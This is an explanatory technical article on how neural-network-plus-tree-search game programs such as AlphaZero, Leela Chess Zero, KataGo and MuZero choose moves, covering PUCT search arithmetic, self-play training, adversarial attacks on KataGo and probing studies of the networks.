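# Interpreting planning in game-playing agents that combine a neural network with tree search

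## How a neural network and a tree search choose a move together

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero, KataGo and MuZero are programs that play board games such as chess and Go better than any human. Each uses a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a single position and returns a probability for every legal move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search tries out continuations, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and combines the results. The program then plays the move the search selects, which is often but not always the move the network initially rated highest.

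Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network arrives at its outputs. These programs are hard to interpret. The network consists of tens of millions of learned numbers whose meaning isn't apparent from reading them. The search procedure is short and easy to read, but it calls the network hundreds or thousands of times for one move. A full explanation of a move has to cover both parts, and most published work has examined only the network.

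As early as 1952, Alan Turing proposed a chess program made of a search function and an evaluation function, and Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same design (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2026). Deep Blue and similar programs used handwritten evaluations and minimax search, which assumes that each side always picks its best reply. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), introduced in 2006, adds future positions to a tree one at a time and explores the moves that look promising more than the others. Early versions judged a new position by playing random moves from it to the end of the game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this method took Go programs to amateur level, where progress stalled.

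In 2017 the AI company DeepMind replaced the random games with a neural network's judgment in AlphaGo Zero, then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

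The other three programs descend from AlphaZero. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source reimplementation for chess that volunteers started in 2018. Anyone can download its networks, so much of the interpretability work done outside DeepMind uses them. KataGo plays Go. Wu built it to reach superhuman strength with roughly a fiftieth of the computation of an earlier replication, as described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's search but runs it on a learned model of the game instead of the rules.

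### From a position to a policy and a value

AlphaZero's chess network receives the board as a stack of 119 eight-by-eight grids, which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Twelve grids mark where each type of piece stands for each side. Others record repetitions, castling rights and move counters, and the stack also includes the seven preceding positions. The program always orients the board from the perspective of the player whose turn it is.

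The input then passes through a body of 20 blocks. Each block applies filters that combine every square with its neighbours and adds the result to the block's input, so information accumulates from block to block. Two small output networks, called heads, take the output of the last block. The policy head scores 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest to give the policy, a probability for each legal move. The value head produces the value, a number between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. Because both heads share the same body, one pass through the network produces both outputs.

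Leela's current networks keep the two heads but use a transformer, the architecture behind language models, as the body. The transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so information can pass between opposite edges of the board within one layer. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) credit this design with adding more than 100 Elo points of playing strength and with tournament wins over Stockfish. The Leela network that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examine in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* has 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. Its value head returns separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and a third head predicts how many moves remain.

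A pass through the network involves no trial moves. The network runs the same fixed sequence of layers on every position, whether it is a dead-drawn endgame or full of sacrifices. With the search switched off, the network can play alone by choosing the move with the highest policy probability.

### One simulation, step by step

The search starts from the current position, the root, and builds its tree through repeated simulations. (Wu calls them playouts.) Each simulation travels from the root down to a position the tree does not yet contain and adds that position. For every move *a* in every position *s* of the tree, the search stores three numbers:

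- *P*(*s*,*a*), the policy's probability for the move, often called the prior, because the network supplies it before any search below that move;
- *N*(*s*,*a*), the visit count, meaning how many simulations have gone through the move so far;
- *Q*(*s*,*a*), the average of all the values that those simulations brought back.

**Selection.** At each position on the way down, the search follows the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

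$$U(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \frac{c\,P(s,a)\,\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}(s)}}{N(s,a) + 1}$$

The first term favors moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves the search has rarely visited. It is larger when the network gave the move a high prior, and it shrinks as the move's own visit count grows in the denominator. The total under the square root adds up the visit counts of all the moves in the position, so a move's bonus slowly rises while the search visits other moves. The constant *c* sets the weight of the bonus relative to the average in the first term. Wu fixed it at 1.1 for KataGo. Schrittwieser and colleagues let it grow very slowly with the number of visits, starting from 1.25.

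As an example with invented numbers, suppose a position has three legal moves, 100 simulations have passed through it, and *c* is 1.1.

| Move | Prior *P* | Visits *N* | Average *Q* | Bonus | Score *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.081 | 0.181 |
| B | 0.10 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.110 | 0.360 |
| C | 0.30 | 11 | −0.20 | 0.275 | 0.075 |

The network gave move A six times the probability of move B, and A has most of the visits. But B has a higher average value from its few visits, so the next simulation goes to B. If the averages didn't change, B would receive each of the next 72 simulations and overtake A's visit count.

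A move with no visits has no average value yet, and programs differ in what they substitute. Leela and KataGo use a stand-in called first-play urgency, which in KataGo is the parent position's value minus a penalty that grows as the search covers more of the policy's probability. The choice matters for moves with tiny priors. With *c* at 1.1, a move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of only about 0.03 after 800 simulations, so the search may never try it, however good it is.

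**Expansion and evaluation.** When the simulation reaches a new position, the search adds it to the tree and runs the network on it once. The policy output sets the prior for each legal move, and the value output is used as the position's evaluation. The older form of MCTS played a random game from the position instead. If the position is checkmate, stalemate or a draw by rule, AlphaZero and Leela score it exactly from the rules without running the network.

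**Backup.** The search carries the new value back up the path to the root and folds it into the average of every move along the way:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N \cdot Q + v}{N + 1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N + 1$$

Here *v* is the new value, and its sign flips at each step because a position good for one player is bad for the other. For example, a simulation might start with move B and end three moves deep, in a position worth +0.4 to the opponent, whose turn it is. This counts as −0.4 for B, and B's average drops from 0.25 to 0.185. Three such results in a row would put A ahead of B again.

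Under minimax, one strong reply for the opponent would immediately set the value of B, however many weaker replies there were. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better, because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the biggest error straight to the root. Averaging responds more slowly, because a refutation has to collect visits before it weighs much in the average. It usually does, because PUCT also selects the opponent's moves from the opponent's point of view and so directs simulations toward strong replies. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this kind of search converges on the minimax value in the limit. A few hundred simulations are far from that limit, though, so the program still acts on a blend of good and bad continuations.

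### Visit counts decide the move

The search stops when it uses up its budget, which is the number of simulations or the time allowed for the move. The program then plays the move with the most visits at the root rather than the one with the highest average, because an average over only a few simulations is unreliable. A move gets hundreds of visits only if its average stays high as the search keeps testing it, or if its prior was very high. Sandmann and colleagues describe how Leela uses this rule to end the search early, once no other move can catch up with the most-visited one in the remaining simulations.

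The tree also shows how the game is expected to continue. A sequence of moves by both sides in the tree is called a line, and the line in which both play best is the principal variation. An engine can estimate the principal variation by starting at the root and repeatedly following the most visited move.

Wu points out that if every move had the same average value, PUCT's visit counts would end up roughly proportional to the policy's priors. With *Q* equal everywhere, the search always picks the move with the largest *P*/(1+*N*), which evens out the ratio of visits to prior across the moves. When the visit counts differ strongly from the policy, the difference therefore has to come from the values the search collected deeper in the tree or, during training, from deliberately added noise.

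A PUCT search can inherit the policy's blind spots because its selection formula includes the policy's prior. In UCT, the older selection rule that Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) compare with PUCT in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, the bonus depends only on visit counts. A UCT search therefore cannot inherit those blind spots, but it spreads its simulations over many more moves and so searches less deeply.

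### How self-play trains the network

AlphaZero learned without any human games. It started with random parameters and played against itself, running 800 simulations for each move. Every position from those games supplied two training targets. One is π, the share of the root visits that each move received. The other is *z*, the final result of the game: −1, 0 or +1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

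$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value *v* toward the actual result. The second is smallest when the policy **p** equals the visit shares. The third penalises large parameters, with weight λ. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets for the next round of training. For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this cycle for 700,000 training steps and 44 million games, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips.

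So the policy learns to predict how a search would distribute its simulations among moves. This is close to naming the best move but not the same task, and a policy that predicts well on average can still go wrong in rare positions. The value estimates how a game ends when the searching program plays both sides, which might differ from the result of perfect play. Because the policy learns from the results of millions of searches, the network can be very strong even without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) puts BT4, a larger Leela network, at grandmaster level on its policy alone, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates KataGo's policy as competitive with top professionals.

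If the policy gives a good move almost no probability, the search rarely visits it, and training on the search's visit counts then keeps that probability low. AlphaZero counters this by mixing random noise into the priors at the root during self-play, and it picks moves in proportion to their visits so that the games vary. Wu found in informal tests that the noise was sometimes too weak, because a good move could look bad on its first evaluation and never get another. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of playouts on each root move it has tried, then subtracts most of the forced playouts from the visit counts used as the training target, so that the policy does not learn to imitate them. Programs switch the noise off in real games.

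A short search seldom departs far from the prior, so it adds little to the policy's training; *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) makes the same point about training on a small budget. More games help train the value more than deeper searches do, because each game yields only one result. Wu's compromise was to run a full search on a quarter of the turns and a much smaller one on the rest, and to train only on the positions that got the full search.

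### Activations and probes

When the network processes a position, each layer produces a set of numbers, called its activations, that the next layer takes as input. In AlphaZero, each of the 20 blocks outputs 16,384 activations (64 squares times 256 channels), which hold what the network has computed about the position so far. No one assigned them meanings, so researchers have to find out what they encode.

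The most common tool is a probe, a small model trained to read one chosen piece of information from the activations. McGrath and colleagues trained probes for chess concepts that a program can calculate for any position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or how freely the pieces can move. For each concept, they recorded one layer's activations on up to 100,000 positions from human games and fitted a weighted sum of those activations to the concept's value, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They then measured the probe's accuracy on positions it had not seen. Repeating this for every block and for many stages of training shows where in the network, and when in its training, a concept becomes readable.

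A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. The board already determines all of these concepts, so the network's layers can't add information about them, but they can put it into a form that a simple probe can read. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw input, to see how much the network's computation had helped, and on random targets, to check that the probes could not fit just anything. As they acknowledge, even a probe that passes both checks establishes only a correlation, because the network may not use the concept in choosing a move even though its activations carry it. To test for use, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

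## How search changes the network's first choice

The network returns the same policy and value every time it evaluates a given position, but the program's move can vary because it also depends on the search budget. An invented position with two legal moves shows how.

### A worked example

Suppose the policy gives a quiet move a prior of 0.95 and a sacrifice a prior of 0.05. Every simulation through the quiet move returns a value of 0.10, and every simulation through the sacrifice returns 0.60. The sacrifice is far better, but the network alone would play the quiet move. Let the constant *c* in the PUCT formula be 1.5, and let an unvisited move have an average value of 0. Both moves score zero at the start, and the first simulation goes to the quiet move.

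As long as all *n* simulations so far have gone to the quiet move, the scores are

$$U_{\text{quiet}} = 0.10 + 1.5 \cdot 0.95 \cdot \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n}, \qquad U_{\text{sacrifice}} = 0 + 1.5 \cdot 0.05 \cdot \sqrt{n}$$

The quiet move's score sinks toward 0.10 as its visits pile up, while the sacrifice's score climbs slowly.

| Simulations so far | Visits, quiet | Visits, sacrifice | Score, quiet | Score, sacrifice | Next simulation |
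|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.813 | 0.075 | quiet |
| 24 | 24 | 0 | 0.379 | 0.367 | quiet |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0.374 | 0.375 | sacrifice |
| 26 | 25 | 1 | 0.379 | 0.791 | sacrifice |
| 51 | 25 | 26 | 0.491 | 0.620 | sacrifice |
| 87 | 25 | 62 | 0.6112 | 0.6111 | quiet |

The search visits the quiet move 25 times before it first tries the sacrifice. That first try raises the sacrifice's average from the placeholder of 0 to 0.60, and the search chooses the sacrifice for 62 simulations in a row, making it the most visited move at simulation 51. The quiet move's bonus keeps growing during this run, until the search returns to the quiet move after 87 simulations.

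A program that runs 40 simulations therefore plays the quiet move, and the same program plays the sacrifice if it runs 60. Half of the delay comes from the low prior, which keeps the search from trying the sacrifice for 25 simulations. The other half comes from the rule that the program plays the most visited move, so the sacrifice has to make up a deficit of 25 visits after the search has found it better. The delay grows quickly as the prior shrinks. With priors of 0.99 for the quiet move and 0.01 for the sacrifice, the search first tries the sacrifice after 191 simulations, and the decision changes at 383.

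Real searches are more complicated, mainly because values change. A sacrifice gives up material at once and wins it back later, so the network may give a low value to the first position after it. If that first visit returned −0.20 instead of 0.60, the search wouldn't return to the sacrifice until simulation 130. If the placeholder value for unvisited moves were −0.10 instead of 0, the search would first try the sacrifice after 35 simulations rather than 25. A real position also usually has dozens of legal moves to divide the simulations among.

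Leela's search also has an optional temperature setting that reshapes the policy before the search uses it, as Sandmann and colleagues describe. For example, a temperature of 1.5 would turn the sacrifice's policy probability of 0.05 into a prior of 0.12. Sandmann and colleagues left this setting out when they analysed the network, so the policy in such an analysis may differ from the priors in the engine's search.

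### What the visit counts approximate

DeepMind's researchers designed the PUCT formula by hand, without deriving it from a statement of what the final visit counts ought to look like. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, supplied such a statement afterwards. They treat the search as choosing a share *y* for each move, with the shares adding up to one, and show that the visit counts approximate the shares that maximise

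$$\sum_a Q_a\, y_a \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P_a \log \frac{P_a}{y_a}, \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

Here *Q* and *P* are the same as in PUCT, *N* is the total number of simulations and |*A*| is the number of legal moves. The first sum is the value the program would expect from picking moves in the proportions given by *y*. Maximizing this sum alone would put all the probability on the move with the highest *Q*. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It becomes very large when *y* gives almost no probability to a move that the policy favors. The factor λ sets how heavily departures from the policy are penalized, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*.

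The link to PUCT takes one line of algebra. Define a move's visit share *ŷ* as its visits plus one, divided by *N* + |*A*|. (The extra visit per move avoids division by zero.) The PUCT score then becomes

$$U_a = Q_a + \lambda_N \frac{P_a}{\hat{y}_a}$$

which is also the rate at which the objective rises when move *a* gets a larger share. Each simulation therefore goes to the move whose extra visit improves the objective fastest. At the optimum no move offers more than any other, so all the scores equal some common number α, and rearranging gives the optimal shares:

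$$y_a = \lambda_N \frac{P_a}{\alpha - Q_a}$$

In the worked example, this formula gives the sacrifice a share of 70.8% after 87 simulations. Its visit share, counting the extra visits, is 63 of 89, which is also 70.8%. The optimum rises to about 90% at 800 simulations and about 97% at 10,000, so the effect of the policy's preference for the quiet move shrinks but does not disappear. Grill and colleagues prove that if the optimum stays fixed, no move's visit share differs from it by more than (|*A*| − 1)/(|*A*| + *N*), which is 3.5 percentage points for 30 legal moves and 800 simulations.

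The optimum shifts during the search, and the visit counts can lag far behind it. After 26 simulations, with a single visit to the sacrifice, the formula already assigns it 51%, while its visit share is 7%. Grill and colleagues give this lag as one reason AlphaZero's method performs worse with few simulations. They also point out that a small number of visits can represent only coarse proportions, and that a move can't gain weight in the training target if the search never tries it.

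As a remedy, the researchers computed the optimal shares directly and used them to choose moves, to guide the simulations and as the training target. They tested this on a scaled-down MuZero. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program clearly beat the original when both ran 5 simulations per decision, but the two were roughly level from about 24 simulations upward. Most of the gain at 5 simulations came from the better training target. The experiments covered only Atari games and simulated robots, with few training runs per setting, so they don't establish how much a chess or Go program would gain.

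The theorem implies that visit counts are an imperfect measure of how good the search found each move, because they mix the values with the policy in proportions that depend on the search budget. The same ratio of visits can reflect a large difference in value in a short search and a tiny one in a long search. The theorem also takes the values as given, so if they are wrong, the optimum will favor the wrong move.

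### How much strength the search adds

Researchers usually measure the effect of search in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network alone at 3,055 and the full program, with five seconds per move, at 5,185. The network alone rated slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, while the full program rated more than 1,400 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. The 2,130-point gap would imply odds of about 200,000 to one, which nobody can have measured directly. The ratings come from a tournament among programs of different strengths.

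KataGo allows a finer look, because published estimates exist for the same 2022 network at several budgets. The first three in the table are from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The last follows from a comparison by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Points gained per extra visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 2,738 | |
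| 8 | 3,063 | 46 |
| 512 | 4,500 | 2.9 |
| 4,096 | 5,124 | 0.17 |

The best human player was rated about 3,850 on this scale. The network alone is therefore at the level of a weak professional, which is lower than the paper rates it elsewhere, and KataGo becomes superhuman at some point beyond 128 visits. Strength rises roughly with the logarithm of the search budget, so each doubling adds a similar number of points but requires twice as many additional simulations as the previous one. The curves for weaker and stronger KataGo networks have similar shapes and differ mainly in height.

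These estimates rest on a long chain of comparisons linking programs that never played each other. The chain starts from the assumption that another Go program, ELF OpenGo, would beat the best human at least 90% of the time. It also assumes that strength is transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The same paper presents an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so transitivity fails for at least some opponents.

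A better network can reach the same playing strength with much less search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network from May 2024 reaches 3,967 Elo with 64 visits, above the highest rating any human has held. They also trained their own Go network, a vision transformer. Its first choices were weaker, and it needed 65,536 visits, about a thousand times as many, to reach about the same rating.

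The figures for Leela are less complete. A bot that plays on the chess site Lichess using only a Leela policy has reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2,600, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) estimates a rating of about 3,050 for a small Leela network with a search of 1,500 positions, based on a 59% score against a version of Stockfish with a known rating. The two ratings aren't directly comparable because they come from different networks and different rating pools. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* also notes that a one-move search, which tries every legal move and picks the one with the best value from the network, plays better than the policy alone.

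Search can also hide weaknesses in the network. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), AlphaZero learned a game that ends in a tie under perfect play, and with search it soon played at that level. Without search, its results were considerably worse. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the network alone sampled its moves from the policy instead of always playing the most probable one. But the network's two outputs were also inconsistent. In one position, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss.

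### When planning helps in training and when at play time

Comparing a finished program with and without search understates what search contributes, because the network also learned from search during training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated search's contribution during training from its contribution during play. They trained variants of MuZero that each used search for some purposes and not others. The variants were tested on eight tasks: two Atari games, a small maze game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and three tasks with simulated bodies. On the scale below, 0 is the score of an untrained policy and 100 is the score of the full program.

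| Full search for training targets | Search to choose moves in training | Search at play time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (one step only) | No | No | 46.7 |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5 |
| No (one step only) | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Search improved training by providing better targets and by steering the program into more instructive situations, which together account for most of the gain. Switching search on at play time added less than ten points to the median. Search at play time was crucial in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-part pendulum, but made little difference in most other tasks. The result is therefore consistent with the large Elo gains above for board games, but those gains may not carry over to other domains.

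The searches used in training didn't need to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to a depth of two moves, the resulting policies were still reasonably strong, even in Sokoban and Go.

More search at play time sometimes hurt. With up to 625 simulations, several times the number used in training for most tasks, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline, and the maze game suffered most. Errors in MuZero's learned model could explain the loss. Hamrick and colleagues checked this by giving the search the real environment instead, and the median still rose by only about 2 points. (They didn't run this test on Go, where Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that more simulations do help.)

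Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which expands every move equally and ignores the policy. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real environment. In Sokoban, which has five possible actions, five steps of this search try each action once, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. This was substantially worse than playing the policy's choice. They suggest that the value is least reliable after moves the policy rarely makes, because training seldom visits those positions. If so, the prior that delays the good sacrifice in the worked example also steers the search away from many bad moves that the network overrates.

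### Endgames with known answers

Elo ratings compare programs with each other, but some endgames permit a stricter test because an exact solver can work out which moves win. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used 22 Go problems from a mathematical treatise on endgames. White can win each one by half a point with perfect play. They added versions of these problems with clearer boundaries between the contested areas, and two larger, easier sets derived from them. A move counted as correct if the solver confirmed it was optimal.

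| Problem set | Positions | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A small search clearly helped the strong network on the hard problems. It helped an early, weak network much less, raising its score on the original set from 40.0% to 43.6%. Husna and Müller then doubled the number of visits ten times, up to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily to around 60% on the hard sets, while the strong network improved at first and then got worse. Part of this decline may be chance, because results varied between runs and each of the 22 problems counts for 4.5 percentage points.

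The same pattern appears in individual positions. In one modified problem, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move in a longer search. In an original problem with a single winning move, the policy favored a losing move. The search correctly shifted away from it, but then toward a different losing move. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further simulations went to that second losing move.

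In the first of these positions, KataGo's estimated chances of winning were high for the losing moves too, so the search had little basis for distinguishing between moves. Grill and colleagues' result helps explain why a larger search budget does not help in such a case. As simulations accumulate, the policy has less influence and the visits depend on ever smaller differences in value, even if those differences are only noise.

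Search also helped the strong network find a winning move more than it helped it find the best one. In perfect-game positions with one theoretically best kind of move, 100 visits raised the network's rate of finding a winning move from 92.6% to 97.6%, and its rate of finding the best one from 82.4% to 85.0%. KataGo's search mainly rewards winning, so it does little to separate a secure win from a slightly better one. In full matches against the solver that started from won positions in the perfect-game set, KataGo with 500 visits kept the win in 90.8% of games.

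Endgame tablebases list the true result of every chess position with few pieces. Husna and Müller summarise a study in which Haque and colleagues checked Leela's moves against these tablebases. More training and deeper search both increased the share of optimal moves. But in some positions the network's first choice was right and a small search switched to a wrong move. Even with a deep search, the strongest network could not solve some difficult five-piece endgames.

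Similar cases occur in chess positions with more pieces, where Leela's policy can misdirect the search even when the solution is short. *Impartial Games* (2022) gives a position with a forced mate in two in which the policy initially ranks another move higher. In a longer puzzle from *Chess AI* (2021), Leela searched 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. The policy gave the correct first move a probability of 7.4%, less than half of what it gave another move. The search spent about the same share of its effort on the correct move, but that was still more than four million positions, so the low prior at the root can't fully explain the failure. Leela found the mate only after the first move had been played.

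### Positions that KataGo misjudges even with large budgets

The errors in endgame problems are small, often half a point, but KataGo also makes an error that loses whole games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained an adversarial program solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The program learned to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it's too late. Human experts can copy the strategy, and amateurs can easily learn to defend against it.

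The adversary won all 1,048 test games against KataGo playing without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when KataGo used ten million, far more than it needs to outplay any human. In the ten-million-visit games, KataGo ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which weakens play somewhat for a given number of visits. More search helped, but too slowly to be a useful defense.

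Averaging cancels the network's errors only when they differ in direction, and here they probably don't. If the network evaluates nearly every position before the ring's capture as though the ring were safe, simulations that stop before the capture all return the same wrong value. Only simulations that reach the capture can correct it, and PUCT is unlikely to explore those lines while both the policy and the averages indicate that the ring is safe.

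KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against them, and one beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. After the developers added examples of that attack to the training, another adversary beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. This adversary's rings were larger and more oblong than the original ones. What KataGo learned from one kind of ring didn't carry over reliably to the next, even though the differences hardly matter to a human player.

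Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which a KataGo network and its adversary took turns training against each other. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. KataGo's developer had suspected that the network's convolutional design was the cause, because it might evaluate a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large groups. The vision transformer, which processes the board differently, was a test of that idea. It lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary at 65,536 visits and misjudged a ring even on an 11×11 board. Tseng and colleagues therefore consider self-play training a more likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may never have to learn about such rings, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer could handle them.

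Larger searches defeated some of the attacks. Two adversaries trained separately against the network from the nine-round experiment won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Another attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones for nothing, won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network and also won less often as the number of visits grew. The number of visits used in training doesn't explain the difference, because none of these adversaries had trained against more than 512 visits, and neither had the two that still won 56% and 42% of games at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which attacks would survive a larger search. Their tests stop with the May 2024 network, and KataGo's development has continued since.

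## What analyses of the network alone leave out

Several studies of these programs build on the work of McGrath and colleagues, who looked for human chess ideas inside AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero is a good test of whether such ideas arise on their own, because it never saw a human game. The researchers said they wanted to capture the "intuitive" aspect of chess play, meaning the network's evaluations and candidate moves, and they left the tree search's calculations to later work.

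### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, which scores features such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, for details such as forks, pins and pawn structure. They probed for each concept in every layer, at many checkpoints of a million-step training run.

For a numerical concept, a probe's score is *r*², the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled the accuracy so random guessing scores 0.

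Many concepts started to become readable around training step 32,000. From step 64,000 onward, a probe on the tenth layer or later could predict Stockfish's overall score with an *r*² above 0.75, which is high for a weighted sum limited to a small part of the activations. A second training run gave very similar results. Concepts that involve threats became more readable over the first several layers, partly because each filter combines only neighboring squares, so it takes several layers to compute where a bishop can go on an open diagonal.

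Probe scores for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move kept rising through the whole network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, without relying on the search. For other concepts, including the total score for threats, probe scores peaked in an early layer and then fell. Later layers may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were not readable in any layer. This may be a limitation of the probes, because the penalty on nonzero weights makes it hard to read anything spread over many squares.

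The researchers also tried to predict the network's value from the concepts. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the fitted piece values settled near those in chess textbooks after 128,000 steps. When they used broader concepts, material mattered first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility at around 32,000 steps. Kramnik, the former world champion and a co-author, described a similar order after comparing games between successive checkpoints, before he had seen these results. A method that doesn't start from human concepts was less conclusive. It split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns, some of which clearly tracked possible moves, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

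These results are good evidence that the network organizes positions in partly human terms, but weaker evidence about how it chooses moves, because probes establish only correlations. McGrath and colleagues considered changing the activations directly, but warned that this could put the network into states it never normally enters.

In two places the researchers needed the search to explain their results. One was the set of positions where the probe for Stockfish's score had its largest errors. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's score favored White more than Stockfish's did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out the coming loss of a queen because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. A simulation in AlphaZero may stop halfway through an exchange, so the network has to account for the capture, which means that what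 it represents depends partly on the search that uses it.

The other case is Kramnik's remark that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before positional play. McGrath and colleagues suggest that early in training, when the policy does not yet strongly favor particular moves, the simulations are spread over too many moves to search as deeply as positional play requires. The supporting evidence is thin. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in games from tactical openings and 343 in games from positional ones, and over the next 64,000 steps it gained 152 and 123. But if the explanation is right, nobody could have found it by analyzing the network alone.

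### One position out of hundreds

Analyzing the network alone is not enough to explain the program's choice of move, because the program plays the move that its search visited most. The visit counts depend on the policy and value that the network returns at hundreds of positions, and on the rules that combine them. The activations at the root come from only one of those positions.

In AlphaZero, the network's activations at the root determine the priors for the root's moves. The search combines these priors with average values that come entirely from other positions. In the example of the quiet move and the sacrifice, the activations at the root are identical whether the program runs 40 simulations or 60, but the program plays a different move in each case.

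AlphaZero's 20 layers of 16,384 activations produce 327,680 numbers for one position. Over 800 simulations this comes to about 262 million, or slightly fewer if some simulations end in positions that the program scores by the game's rules instead of the network. They would be easy to store, at about a gigabyte with four bytes each, but an analysis of the root covers only about one eight-hundredth of them.

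The same network evaluates every position in the tree, so whatever researchers learn about it applies throughout the tree. A probe that can read king safety at the root can probably also read it at a position ten moves deep. But the root's activations don't show which positions the search reached, how their values compared, or how those differences shifted the visit counts.

An analysis of the network at the root leaves out whatever the network has not computed in its one pass and the program still has to compute by searching. This is true even though the position, the network's parameters and the search code together determine the whole search, apart from effects such as the timing of parallel threads. The board likewise determines every concept that McGrath and colleagues probed for, whether or not the network has computed it.

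How much the search at the root matters varies by position. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' policies in the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two of the networks gave about 90% of the probability to one standard reply, and the other two gave between 85% and 90% to another. The two replies are roughly equal according to chess theory. If the search also gives them similar values, the visit counts will stay close to the policy, and the network alone will predict the move well. The network alone predicts poorly when the search finds a difference in value that is not reflected in the policy.

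A recent paper, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, analyzes Leela's BT4 network without its tree search. It splits each layer into many simpler components, called features, most of which are inactive in any given position. The researchers remove one feature at a time and measure how the probability of a move changes. Unlike a probe, this tests which features the network uses. They then link the influential features into a pathway from the board to the move.

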